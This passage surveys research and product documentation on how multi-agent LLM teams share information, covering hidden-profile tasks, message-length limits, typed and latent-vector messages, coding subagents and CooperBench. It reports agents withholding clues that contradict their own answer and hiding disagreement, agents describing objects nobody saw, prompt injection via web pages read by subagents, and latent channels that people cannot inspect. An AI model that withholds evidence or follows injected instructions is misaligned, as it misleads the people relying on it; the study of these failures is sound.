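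The researchers estimated these rates from the conversations of nine LLMs on hidden-profile tasks. The gain from discussion shrank as teams moved further above their own thresholds, as the formula predicts. Agents told to value cohesion hid their disagreements, which could push a team above its threshold. Models that reason before they answer voiced disagreement more often, but they also quickly adopted the majority's answer, so their teams stayed above the threshold whatever their instructions. They tended to share the clues that supported their own answer and withhold those that didn't.

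The agents in these tests could send only a recommendation and at most one clue per round. Their "private" answer was a reply to a separate question, given after a promise that nobody else would see it, so it may not show what a model would otherwise have done. *c* seems to have a causal effect, since forcing agents to hide every disagreement removed nearly all of the gain. Preventing them from hiding any disagreement helped only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the other three already gave the same answer in public and in private.

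A shared bias can produce the same result. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) traces biased agreement to individual bias and conformity, and reports that biased agreement fell when a team mixed different agents.

### What helped, and for which models

Several changes to the conversation improved accuracy on HiddenBench, but a change that helped one model could hurt another. The baselines differ because the tests used different subsets of the tasks.

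| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent's first message contains all it knows | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 92.6% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 98.2% |
| Exchange facts and doubts, then decide | GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.3% | 74.3% |
| State the evidence before recommending | Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 55.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.3% | 35.9% (could be chance) |
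| One of four agents has to dissent | GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% |

Agents can easily put everything into the first message when each has about a dozen short facts, but not when each has read a different part of a large codebase. The second change is more practical. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the favourite may be wrong. Each agent then sums up the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before it votes. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The procedure addresses both withheld facts and premature agreement, so the results don't show which part of it matters more.

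Forcing agents to dissent is risky. It suits a model whose agents give in too easily, but it wrecked discussions between Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, which had been going well without it. Instructing agents to be honest seems less risky. When Mansuri and colleagues tested this, agents hid their disagreements less and gained more from discussion. Switching off a model's reasoning also increased the gain, though it presumably makes the model worse at tasks that need reasoning.

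Babu and colleagues left the agents unchanged and added a controller to direct the conversation. After each message, every agent reports a probability for each option. The controller uses these reports, along with signs of repetition and new evidence, to decide whether to ask for a challenge, a clarification, a new fact, or a contribution from an agent that has said little. The version with fixed rules averaged 83 per cent over 12 models, compared with 26 per cent when the agents took turns. Removing the request to quiet agents lowered the score most. The comparison with turn-taking isn't exact, because the turn-taking scores come from all 65 tasks, while the controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests it was tested on only 45. The system also needs a lot of compute, because it tries out possible next messages before choosing one.

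A facilitator can help people as well. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three people worked on a hiring decision with a hidden profile. An LLM facilitator, which stepped in when it judged that a group needed help, raised the share of groups that agreed on the right candidate from 32.6 to 56.5 per cent.

Free conversation can also help agents that already have all the facts. Wang and colleagues gave three agents all the information and let them discuss the job allocation. With all four models they tried, the team did better than a single agent with the same information. GLM-4.7 rose from 58.5 to 79.5 and GPT-4.1-mini from 40.5 to 55.0. In one failure, the single agent worked out that three jobs would take seven hours of a worker who had only six, but assigned them anyway. In the team, the worker whose limits the plan exceeded turned it down.

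## How short can a message be before it fails?

An agent can fit a dozen short facts into one message, but it has to leave out most of a long manual. How much it can safely omit depends on whether it knows what the recipient is trying to find out.

### Looking up one entry

Chu and Shen isolate this problem in a lookup task. One agent holds a maintenance manual that lists *K* error codes and marks each as needing service or not. Another agent knows which code a machine is showing. The team has to say whether the machine needs service.

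Suppose only the manual holder may send a message, and it doesn't know the code. A manual with *K* yes-or-no entries can take 2ᴷ forms, but there are fewer than 2ᴷ different messages shorter than *K* bits. If the agent always sends fewer than *K* bits, at least two different manuals must produce the same message. Those manuals disagree about some code, and when a machine shows that code, the recipient will give the wrong answer for one of them. Kremer, Nisan and Ron proved in 1999 that even if occasional errors are allowed, the message must still grow in proportion to *K*.

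If the other agent speaks first, it can name the code in log₂ *K* bits, rounded up, and the manual holder can reply with one bit. The table compares these minimums with the tokens that two real message formats used to send the whole manual:

| Entries | Bits, one-way | Bits, asking first | Tokens with entries written out | Tokens in compact code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 124 | 19–21 |
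| 64 | 64 | 7 | 460 | 28–33 |
| 256 | 256 | 9 | Not tested | 66–78 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 11 | Not tested | 233–251 |

In the main experiment, a program copied entries from a manual into messages in the form "E017=1", and the messages for each question could total at most 64 tokens. Half of the 100 manuals had 16 entries and half had 64. Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code sent the first message. They answered 74 correctly when a fixed rule that didn't use the code selected as many entries as would fit.

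Even the 74 correct answers overstate how well the one-way message worked. The message held seven entries, and the right one was among them in only 29 cases, so the other 45 correct answers were guesses at a yes-or-no question. The models did worse when they chose the entries themselves, because they sent fewer than would fit (2.8 on average for the 9B model and 4.9 for the 27B). When both agents could see the code from the start, one ten-token message was enough to answer every question.

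### Tokens sent and tokens spent

Written out as "E017=1", each entry takes more than seven tokens to convey one bit. Chu and Shen therefore tried a denser format, in which a program writes the manual as a string of hexadecimal digits. Each digit stands for four entries in an order that the recipient knows. For comparison, they also wrote the manual as a plain string of 0s and 1s. With a limit of 64 tokens, the 27B model gave this many correct answers out of 25:

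| Entries | Asking first | Hexadecimal | 0s and 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 64 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 256 | 25 | 22 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 25 | 18 | 15 |

For the two smaller sizes, the complete hexadecimal manual fits within the limit, and asking first has no advantage. The larger manuals don't fit, so the program cut them off.

The complete 1,024-entry manual fits in 256 tokens, but the recipient still has to decode it. To find entry 700, it must locate the 175th digit, convert that digit into four bits and read the last bit. The model got this decoding wrong in three of 25 cases until it had a higher reasoning limit, and it was fully confident in two of those three wrong answers.

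A message therefore costs the team the tokens it sends and also the tokens its models use to write and read it. The two costs can point in opposite directions, as these averages for the 27B model show:

| Manual | Method | Tokens sent | Tokens used by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 64 entries | One-way, entries written out | 61 | 4,680 |
| | Asking first | 28 | 12,203 |
| 1,024 entries | One-way, hexadecimal | 244 | 5,095 |
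| | Asking first | 28 | 42,604 |

Asking first takes three model calls instead of one, and the agent holding the large manual presumably has to read all 1,024 entries to find the right one. Asking is better when messages are scarce, but for the large manual the compact code uses about an eighth as many total tokens and is only slightly less accurate. A program wrote the code in these tests, though. A language model that had to encode the manual itself would use more tokens and might make mistakes.

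### Questions that never arrive

Asking first works only if the agent sends its question. Gemma-4-E4B left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, nearly always because the message was empty. It answered 35 questions correctly when it was meant to ask first and 37 with the one-way message. In the 16 exchanges where the messages included both the code and the right entry, it answered correctly every time.

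Qwen3.5-9B left out the code more often with a higher token limit, in 1 of 100 cases at 64 tokens and 6 of 100 at 1,024. Without the code, the recipient should have reported 50 per cent confidence, but when it was wrong it had nearly always reported complete certainty.

A message can also fail because of how the team divides its token budget. In the compatibility task, where one agent knows an order and another knows the product, Chu and Shen had the agents take turns sending facts they selected, again with 64 tokens in total. The first speaker's three relevant facts would have fit in 19 of its 21 tokens, but a cautious planning guide in its prompt advised sending at most two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from 46 of 60 conversations with the 9B model and 40 of 60 with the 27B, and the teams got 50 and 53 answers right, respectively. With 32 tokens per agent and a guide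 limit of four facts, both models got all 60 right.

### Typed messages

Chu and colleagues, who built MASBench, tried typed messages on four models besides GPT-5-nano. Their question-answering task splits the evidence for each question between two agents. Each line of a typed message must be a question, a reply or a final answer, and the prompt asks agents to be brief. The score, out of 100, measures how many words the team's answer shares with the correct one.

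| Model | Score, free text | Score, typed | Tokens, free text | Tokens, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.1 | 33.5 | 1,261 | 530 |
| GPT-5-nano | 43.4 | 49.7 | 567 | 155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50.9 | 55.5 | 589 | 324 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54.4 | 55.2 | 716 | 208 |
| Qwen-Plus | 55.8 | 59.2 | 382 | 161 |

All five models wrote 45 to 73 per cent fewer tokens with typed messages and scored at least as well. One reason the scores didn't drop is that typed messages discourage agents from answering too early. In one recorded case, the agents had to say which of two writers had won more awards. Alice's documents listed three awards for the first writer, and Bob's listed four for the second. In free conversation, Alice wrote that her documents showed no awards for the second writer, named the first and ended the exchange before Bob wrote anything. In the typed version, she asked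 about the second writer's awards, Bob listed them, and she gave the right answer.

The typed prompt also requires the first message to contain a question and no answer. Some of the gain may come from this rule and the request for brevity, both of which an agent could follow in ordinary prose.

In the meeting task, five agents look for a twenty-minute slot. Chu and colleagues first added a record of each agent's free times and of the slots the team had proposed and rejected. They then added a procedure in which agents name the parts of the week that suit them, propose exact slots, and vote 1 or 0 on a numbered list. The table gives the share of meetings arranged, with the tokens sent in brackets:

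| Model | Free text | With a record | With a record and typed phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% (1,116) | 2% (1,763) | 42% (2,942) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 17% (999) | 36.5% (1,805) | 62.5% (933) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 22.5% (418) | 38% (572) | 63% (905) |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% (515) | 40% (1,168) | 63.5% (1,044) |

Three of the four teams used more tokens in total with typed messages than in free conversation, even though the individual messages were shorter.

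In one of the failed attempts to schedule a meeting, a message was too short to be understood. By the fifth round, four agents had said yes to Day 4 at 08:00, which suited everybody, but the fifth replied only "Day 4 08:00-08:20." The agent counting votes couldn't tell whether this was a yes, so it left the slot pending, and the team ran out of rounds. With the typed procedure, the fifth agent voted for the same slot with a single digit, 1, and the team had agreed on the meeting by round 3. The digit was shorter than the fragment, but it was clear because the agents had agreed what a 1 in that position would mean.

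### State, observation and comment

MASBench's third task is a grid game. Four to eight agents have 50 rounds to find wood, sand and stone and carry them to warehouses that each accept limited amounts of each material. An agent sees only the cells around it. Once a round it may send a message to one teammate within range, and the message arrives in the next round.

The structured version of these messages has three parts:

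- STATE gives the sender's name, position, load, current goal and next action. A program fills this in.
- OBS gives one fact from the sender's evidence, such as a warehouse's position and remaining capacity.
- MSG is one short sentence written by the language model, such as a plan or a request.

The first part therefore includes the sender's intention, the second is an observation, and the third can be anything. The program also checks each message before sending it and rejects coordinates, quantities and capacities that the agent's evidence doesn't support. The agents in PARTNR, which had no such check, wrote about objects that nobody had seen.

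In the results below, every agent keeps a record of what it has seen. When messages are allowed, it also decides each round whether to send one and to whom. A score of 100 means the agents did as well as a plan made by a program that can see the whole map.

| Model | Score, no messages | Score, free text | Score, structured | Tokens sent, free text | Tokens sent, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
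| GPT-5-nano | 50.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 3,916 | 2,105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.8 | 28.6 | 30.4 | 1,984 | 1,592 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.1 | 2,527 | 1,857 |
| Qwen-Plus | 53.4 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 3,548 | 2,167 |

Most of the benefit came from having messages at all, which added 3 to 9 points. The format added another 1 to 2. The gain from the format is small and the averages have no error bars, but it also appeared for all four models when a program picked the recipient at random.

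The savings change when the count includes the tokens agents use to decide whether to write. The structured format then saved even more for GPT-5-nano, cutting its total from 10,016 to 3,587 tokens, but less for the other three models. Qwen-Plus's total fell from 5,342 to 4,436 tokens, Gemini's by under 3 per cent and DeepSeek's by under 1 per cent.

Two cases from the game show what a short message has to contain. In the first, an agent carrying four units of sand could see only one warehouse, which took no more sand. A teammate wrote that another warehouse, at (3,15), had room for sand and stone. The agent delivered its load there, which raised the team's score from 8 to 12.

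In the second case, a teammate wrote that the warehouse at (3,8) had "sand capacity". When the agent arrived, it saw no room left for sand. It decided that its own view must be out of date, trusted the teammate's "verified report" and tried to unload anyway, which failed. Including the time of observation, such as "as of round 15", would have taken a few tokens and might have helped the agent choose the newer evidence.

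### Measuring what a summary keeps

Chu and Shen can calculate how much information a probability leaves out because they generated the cases themselves. Nobody knows the true probabilities for an ordinary summary of a long history, so researchers use language models to estimate how much the summary leaves out.

*SUMONE* (2026) does this by hiding parts of the original text. A summariser reads the whole history and writes a summary *S*. A program then blanks out some passages, *M*, and another model tries to restore them from the summary and the remaining text, *T*. The summary's contribution is

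*I(M; S | T) = H(M | T) − H(M | S, T)*

where *H* is the uncertainty about the missing passages. The first term doesn't depend on the summary, so the better the second model can restore the passages, the more the summary has kept.

Suppose the kitchen agent's log records which of eight cupboards holds the plates, and the program blanks out that detail. If all eight are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits. The message "I found plates in the kitchen" removes none of it, while "The plates are in the cupboard to the left of the sink" removes all of it. SUMONE uses this reduction in uncertainty to train the summariser, so it needs neither example summaries nor a score on a later task.

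The drawback is that every detail counts, including those no teammate will ever need. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reduces this problem by measuring only the information a summary keeps given a particular question, then dividing by the summary's length to get bits per token. This resembles asking first, because the summariser knows the question before it writes.

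High information per token isn't enough either. A capable model misread the hexadecimal manual three times in 25, even though the manual kept every bit of the original. SUMONE's test may catch some of these cases, because a model does the restoring and will fail if the summary is too dense for it.

### Messages that skip the words

A language model works internally with long lists of numbers and converts them to words one token at a time. The recipient then converts the words back into numbers. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, reviews 18 systems in which agents exchange the numbers directly. They send three main things:

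- Embeddings are the lists of numbers that stand for words at the model's input. In a system called CIPHER, the sender transmits an average of many words' embeddings, weighted by how likely it was to choose each one. An agent that would have written "drawer" with a probability of 70 per cent and "sideboard" with 30 sends a blend of the two, so some of its uncertainty gets through.
- Hidden states are the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next. They reflect the sender's intermediate processing and the context it has read. One system puts the sender's hidden state for its last token into the same position in the recipient.
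- The key-value cache is the model's working record of everything it has read, with entries for every token at every layer. A recipient that gets the cache can carry on as if it had read the sender's context itself.

Liu argues for such messages mainly because they can hold more information. One token from a typical vocabulary conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a single hidden state can hold more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the advantage because, as Liu notes, a text message can use many tokens, and a hidden state's capacity doesn't show how much of it the recipient can use. Text also often carries less than it could. The one-way messages in the lookup task were 61 tokens long, enough in principle for about 900 bits, but they conveyed only seven entries.

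The counting argument from the lookup task also applies to internal states. A sender that doesn't know the question must still send the whole manual in some form. Passing on the cache does this without the sender having to choose or word a message, which probably makes it most useful when the sender can't predict what the recipient will need. But a full cache is large, so *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends it for only one layer, chosen for the task. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) selects what to send based on what the recipient needs, as an agent can when its teammate asks first.

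Two agents can exchange internal states only if those states mean the same thing in both models, so the agents must run on the same model or on models whose internal states have been aligned. The developer also needs access to both models' internals, which companies rarely give when they sell access to their models.

Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, train an adapter that translates one model's cache for another. An earlier adapter, Cache-to-Cache, translates token by token, so both models must have read the same text. This makes it unsuitable for a team whose agents have read different things. The new adapter sends a compressed summary of what the recipient lacks. When the two models had different contexts, it improved the rate of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and a word-overlap score by 7.5 per cent, and it ran 8.5 times as fast as communication by text. In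 tests with a shared context, a 13-megabyte version could be more accurate than the 956-megabyte Cache-to-Cache adapter. Rossi and colleagues describe these as early experiments.

People also can't read hidden states sent as messages. If a household agent reports a kettle that doesn't exist, a developer can find the error in a text message but not in a hidden state. MASBench's check for unsupported coordinates would have no stated coordinates to check. Liu recommends internal states when the agents are closely linked, share a model or a common internal format, need speed, and exchange messages that no user has to see. Text is better when people need to oversee the work or when the agents belong to different organisations.

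### Did the recipient use the message?

It is harder to show that an internal-state message has communicated anything. Adding the message may improve a team's results even if the recipient ignores its content, for instance because any extra input changes how the recipient reasons. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) makes this objection to studies that report only higher accuracy. It tests for communication by changing the message and checking whether the recipient's behaviour changes with it.

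*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that run on diffusion models, which write by refining a whole passage at once. The agents exchange a compact message that fills four slots. Each agent keeps its own draft, so the researchers can test the message by replacing it without changing anything else the recipient has.

Comparisons between internal states and text also need care, because the teams being compared often differ in other ways. *LatCom* (2026) compares text, full internal states and compressed ones, while keeping the roles, prompts and scoring the same.

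### Vectors that the recipient can take apart

Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, propose a message that consists of numbers but can be turned back into words. They call it a hyperdimensional symbolic message. Their agents are small networks trained by reinforcement learning, not LLMs. In household terms, the method works as follows:

1. Sender and recipient share a dictionary. Each entry, such as "plates", "location" or "cupboard", has its own random list of numbers, typically 64 to 256 of them. Two random lists of this length have almost no similarity.
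2. To say that the location is the cupboard, the sender *binds* the two lists. This is a kind of multiplication, and it produces a list of the same length that resembles neither.
3. To add that there are four plates, it binds "count" to "four" and *bundles* the two results by adding them. The sum still resembles each part.
4. It binds this sum to "plates" and adds the lists for any other objects.

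To find the plates, the recipient reverses the binding with "plates" and then with "location". This leaves a noisy version of the list for "cupboard". The recipient compares it with every location in the dictionary and picks the closest.

The message has a fixed length, so each item becomes harder to recover as the sender adds more. Song and colleagues show that if a message is the sum of *n* items, each a list of *D* numbers, its similarity to any one of them averages 1/√*n*, with random variation of about 1/√*D*. With 25 items, the average similarity is 0.2. The variation is 0.18 with 32 numbers, almost as large as the similarity itself, but falls to 0.06 with 256 numbers and 0.03 with 1,024. Reversing the binding adds further noise.

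In experiments, agents did badly with messages of 32 numbers, 128 were enough for most conditions in a simpler task, and decoding was nearly perfect with 512.

These messages are not short. In a published example from a StarCraft battle, an agent reports its own type and health, those of the three teammates it can see, their positions and its last two moves. Each value comes from a small set, so a plain code would need fewer than 100 bits. At 32 bits per number, a vector of 256 takes 8,192. The extra length protects the message against interference, as the next table shows. The attack in the last column shifts every number in the direction that most disrupts the recipient's choice of action:

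| Task | Message type | Success, no attack | Success, strongest one-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Symbolic vectors | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| | Learned vectors (CroMAC) | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| | Action values (MAIC-AME) | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| StarCraft | Symbolic vectors | 79.0% | 25.1% |
| | Learned vectors (CroMAC) | 64.5% | 0.8% |
| | Action values (MAIC-AME) | 77.8% | 6.2% |

Song and colleagues replaced the symbolic vectors with learned ones and kept the rest of their system. On a foraging task with an 11 × 11 grid, success without noise fell from 96.1 to 74.3 per cent. Heavy random noise lowered success by about 14 points in both versions. The symbolic vectors evidently made the task easier to learn, but in this test they weren't more resistant to noise.

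Agents that use these messages need the same dictionary but not the same model. They can't mention anything the dictionary lacks, and they have to round measurements such as distance, usually to one of 5 or 10 values.

Song and colleagues tested the messages with LLMs by replacing one trained agent in a StarCraft team with an LLM. A program decoded the other agents' vectors into sentences for the LLM, and encoded what the LLM had seen and done into vectors for the others. Without an LLM, the team won 79.0 per cent of one type of battle. With DeepSeek V3.2, it won 68.4 per cent using vectors of 256 numbers and 74.1 per cent using vectors of 1,024. With GLM-4.7, it won 31.6 and 36.4 per cent respectively.

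The translation evidently works well enough for a mixed team to play. But the LLM read only ordinary sentences, and nobody tested sending it the other agents' observations as text without first converting them to vectors. Messages between LLM agents normally arrive intact, so a team made up entirely of LLMs would gain little from the protection the extra numbers provide.

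## What do coding and research agents pass to each other?

Many developers already run several coding agents at once. The software blogger Willison (2026) noted in March that many coding tools now let one agent start others.

Observations, beliefs and intentions all have counterparts in software work. Suppose two agents are working on a web application and a login test has started to fail. The agent that ran the test could send any of these:

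- an observation: "test_login fails at line 88 of auth.py with the error 'token expired'."
- a belief: "The new clock setting is probably the cause."
- an intention: "I am rewriting check_token, and it will need a second argument from now on."

By stating its intention, the agent claims a function to work on and tells its teammates that other code will have to call it differently. A teammate whose files call check_token must add the new argument to those calls, even though nobody has edited those files. In research work, an observation is a passage from a web page, a belief is a conclusion drawn from several pages, and an intention is a claim on a topic to search.

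Coding agents can often check what a teammate tells them. If both work on the same copy of the code, the sender can give a file path instead of the file's contents, and the recipient can open the file or rerun a test. If each has its own copy, which keeps their edits from conflicting, the path may lead the recipient to an older version of the file.

### How a subagent reports back

The simplest arrangement is a subagent, which a main agent starts for a side task such as searching the code. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally starts a subagent without the main agent's conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the subagent receives its own instructions, the project's standing instructions and a prompt that the main agent writes. The main agent has to put any relevant file paths, error messages and decisions into that prompt. Only the subagent's final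 message comes back, so the subagent can read dozens of files without adding any of them to the main agent's context.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's concepts page *Subagents*, Codex subagents return summaries instead of raw output because test logs and search notes can bury the user's requirements, and because a model performs worse as its context fills with less relevant material.

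A good summary combines beliefs with pointers to the evidence. OpenAI's how-to page *Subagents* describes workers that handle large batches of similar jobs and return results in a fixed format. In its example, each worker reports a file path, a risk, a summary and a follow-up step. The risk is the worker's judgement, and the path lets the main agent check it.

Details can still get lost when the subagent writes its report, and again if the main agent condenses the report for the user. Anthropic advises users who need the exact wording to ask for it in the prompt.

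According to Anthropic, Claude Code also labels a subagent's report as subagent output and warns that any approvals in it don't come from the user. This matters because a subagent may have read a web page containing instructions aimed at the main agent. The label doesn't give the source of each fact in the report.

Claude Code can also create a fork, a subagent that starts with the main agent's entire conversation. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, in a version from mid-2026, recommends forks when a fresh subagent would need too much background. A fork still returns only its final result. It can cost less than a fresh subagent that needs the same context, because the model provider can reuse stored processing of the conversation.

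### Task lists and mailboxes

Subagents mostly report to the agent that started them. Claude Code also has agent teams, in which a lead agent starts several teammates that can write to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes two channels.

The first is a shared task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and an agent can't claim a task until the team has finished the tasks it depends on. When two agents try to claim the same task at once, a file lock lets only one succeed, so avoiding the conflict doesn't depend on how either agent words its messages.

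The second channel is a mailbox for each agent. An agent addresses each message to one teammate by name, and has to send separate copies to reach everyone. When a teammate stops work, the program sends its final answer to the lead.

The task list works only if agents keep it up to date. Anthropic warns that teammates sometimes forget to mark a task as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. These agents fail in their duty to announce the end of a joint commitment, even though they only have to change a status. The list also doesn't stop two teammates with different tasks from overwriting each other's edits, so Anthropic recommends giving each teammate its own set of files.

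Teammates can also write a plan before they change any code. A teammate in this mode sends its plan to the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves it immediately, without the lead's review. The step makes the teammate think ahead, but it doesn't give the lead a chance to spot a conflict.

Claude Code sessions that belong to the same user can also exchange messages. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* specifies that these messages carry only text, not history or files. In its example, one session reports that it has finished changing a database's structure, names the new column, and adds that the other session can now safely build on the updated code. The first two are observations that the recipient can check. The claim that it is safe to build on the code is a belief, and the recipient would need to know which tests the sender ran to judge it.

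In OpenAI's tools for developers who build their own agents, by contrast, the main agent and its subagents have separate contexts but share one set of files, so a subagent can find a teammate's changes without being sent a message. OpenAI still warns that agents editing the same files must coordinate.

All these descriptions come from the companies that make the products. They are good evidence of what the products do, but they don't measure how well agents use the channels. Anthropic still labels agent teams experimental and leaves them off by default.

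### Full history or a summary?

In June 2025, two companies published advice that seemed to conflict. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against teams of agents altogether. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants a copy of Flappy Bird. The main agent asks one subagent for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird. The first builds something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second builds a bird that moves wrongly, and a final agent has to combine them.

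Sending both subagents the user's original request would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because in real work the details that matter accumulate over a long conversation and many tool calls. Yan therefore recommends sharing an agent's full record, not just individual messages.

Even that doesn't solve the problem if the two subagents work at the same time, because each has to choose a visual style without seeing the other's choice. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions lead to bad results. The message "I am drawing the bird" accurately states an agent's intention but leaves out its choice of style, which will cause the conflict.

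Yan concluded that developers should default to a single agent that works through the steps in order. When the history grows too long, a separate model can compress it into the key details, events and decisions, though Yan warned that this is hard to get right.

The next day, Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a lead agent that splits a question into parts and subagents that search the web in parallel and condense what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system did 90.2 per cent better than a single Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

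The gain doesn't show that summaries are a good way to share findings, because the team probably used far more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and teams use about 15 times as many. If that ratio held in the test, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic attributes the success of such systems mainly to using enough tokens. The comparison also didn't include a team whose subagents returned their full notes.

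Anthropic's early failures involved messages from the lead to its subagents. When the lead wrote only a short instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then taught the lead to give each subagent an objective, an output format, suggested tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

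The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic also wrote that most coding tasks have fewer independent parts than research tasks, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Two subagents that edit the same program can break each other's results, while two that read different web pages risk only duplicating work.

### What each company has changed since

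Ten months later, Cognition had put some teams of agents into use. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, still advises against several agents writing code in parallel, but reports success when several agents contribute and only one writes. How much the agents share depends on the helper's job:

| Helper's job | What the helper receives | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Review finished code | The code changes, with none of the coding agent's history | A list of bugs, which the coding agent filters |
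| Advise on a hard step | The coding agent's full history and a broad question | Guidance, or an instruction to read a certain file and ask again |
| Do part of a large job | A task from a managing agent | Results, which the managing agent combines |

Yan reports that review works best when the reviewer knows nothing about how the code came about, which goes against the advice to share everything. The reviewer has to work out what the code does and can question choices that the coding agent took for granted, and its short context makes it better at noticing subtle errors. On changes written by Devin, the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per change, about 58 per cent of them severe. The coding agent then uses its knowledge of the user's instructions to decide which reports to act on. Yan gives no figure for a reviewer that shares the history, so we have only Cognition's word that sharing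 makes the reviewer worse.

By contrast, Cognition sends an adviser a copy of everything, because the agent asking for help may not know which details matter. This resembles the manual lookup, where a sender that doesn't know the question has to send the whole manual. Sending everything worked well between two strong models, but poorly when a small model consulted a stronger one, because the small model didn't know when it needed help or what to ask.

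Yan reports that managing agents assumed their subagents knew things they had never been told, and gave overly detailed instructions about code the managers hadn't studied. Subagents also didn't pass on discoveries that affected other subagents' work unless Cognition specifically worked on this.

Anthropic has moved towards more sharing between agents. In mid-2026 it described letting Claude start its own forks as experimental, but by late 2026 forks were on by default in interactive sessions, so an agent can give a helper its full history when a short prompt isn't enough. Anthropic has also added direct messages between agents, although it still recommends a single session or subagents for work on the same file or with many dependencies.

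Both companies let some helpers start with the full history but keep the reply short. Neither has published a comparison of the two approaches at equal cost. More context may not always help, since full responses hurt the recipients in the maze tests, but those recipients had to reread their partner's output before every move.

### Two coding agents, two features

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University and SAP Labs, is the best independent test of coding agents that talk to each other. It has 652 tasks built from 12 open-source software libraries. Each task has two features to add to the same program. The features are compatible but usually affect the same code, and in 77.3 per cent of tasks the reference solutions conflict when combined. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines.

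Two agents each receive one feature to implement, and neither can see the description of the other's feature. They work in separate copies of the code, with up to 100 actions each, and can send messages at any time, which the recipient sees at its next step. A program then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features, and the pair succeeds only if all the tests pass. For comparison, a single agent implements both features, and pairs also work without messages.

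| Model | One agent, both features | Pair with messages | Pair without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.9% | 27.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.4% |

Across the five models, pairs solved 46 per cent fewer tasks than single agents. The paper's abstract gives 30 per cent, and an analysis that adjusts for difficulty gives 41 per cent. None of the differences between pairs with and without messages is statistically significant.

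Poor communication explains only part of the gap between pairs and single agents. A single agent sees every change it has made and has nothing to merge, while a pair has to merge two programs that neither agent has seen together. The experiment shows that talking freely did not make up for working on separate copies of the code, but it did not include pairs that could read each other's files, as OpenAI's subagents can.

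In a smaller test on 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to pass its tests, the jobs also got bigger, which probably explains part of the fall.

### Fewer conflicts, no more successes

Agents spent up to 20 per cent of their steps on messages, divided about equally between plans, questions and status updates. The messages reduced merge conflicts for four of the five models. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 per cent of runs where an agent opened with a plan and in 51.5 per cent of other runs. Runs without conflicts also contained more exact line numbers (32.6 mentions against 22.5) and more plans per question. These are correlations, and Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents ask more questions because they are already in trouble.

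This didn't lead to more successes partly because the conflicts that the agents avoided by talking were apparently ones that a simple merging rule could resolve anyway. With an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed the tests in 20.4 per cent of tasks with messages and 13.9 per cent without. When Khatua and colleagues let the program keep both agents' lines wherever they conflicted, the figures rose to 26.6 and 26.7 per cent.

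Messages seldom settled the harder question of what the code should do. In one task, two agents had to extend a function that groups items in a list. One was adding an option for case sensitivity, which had to be off by default, and the other was adding an option to reverse the order. They exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about which lines each would edit. The first agent mentioned the correct default, but the second later reported that the option was on by default. Neither noticed the contradiction, and the pair failed the task.

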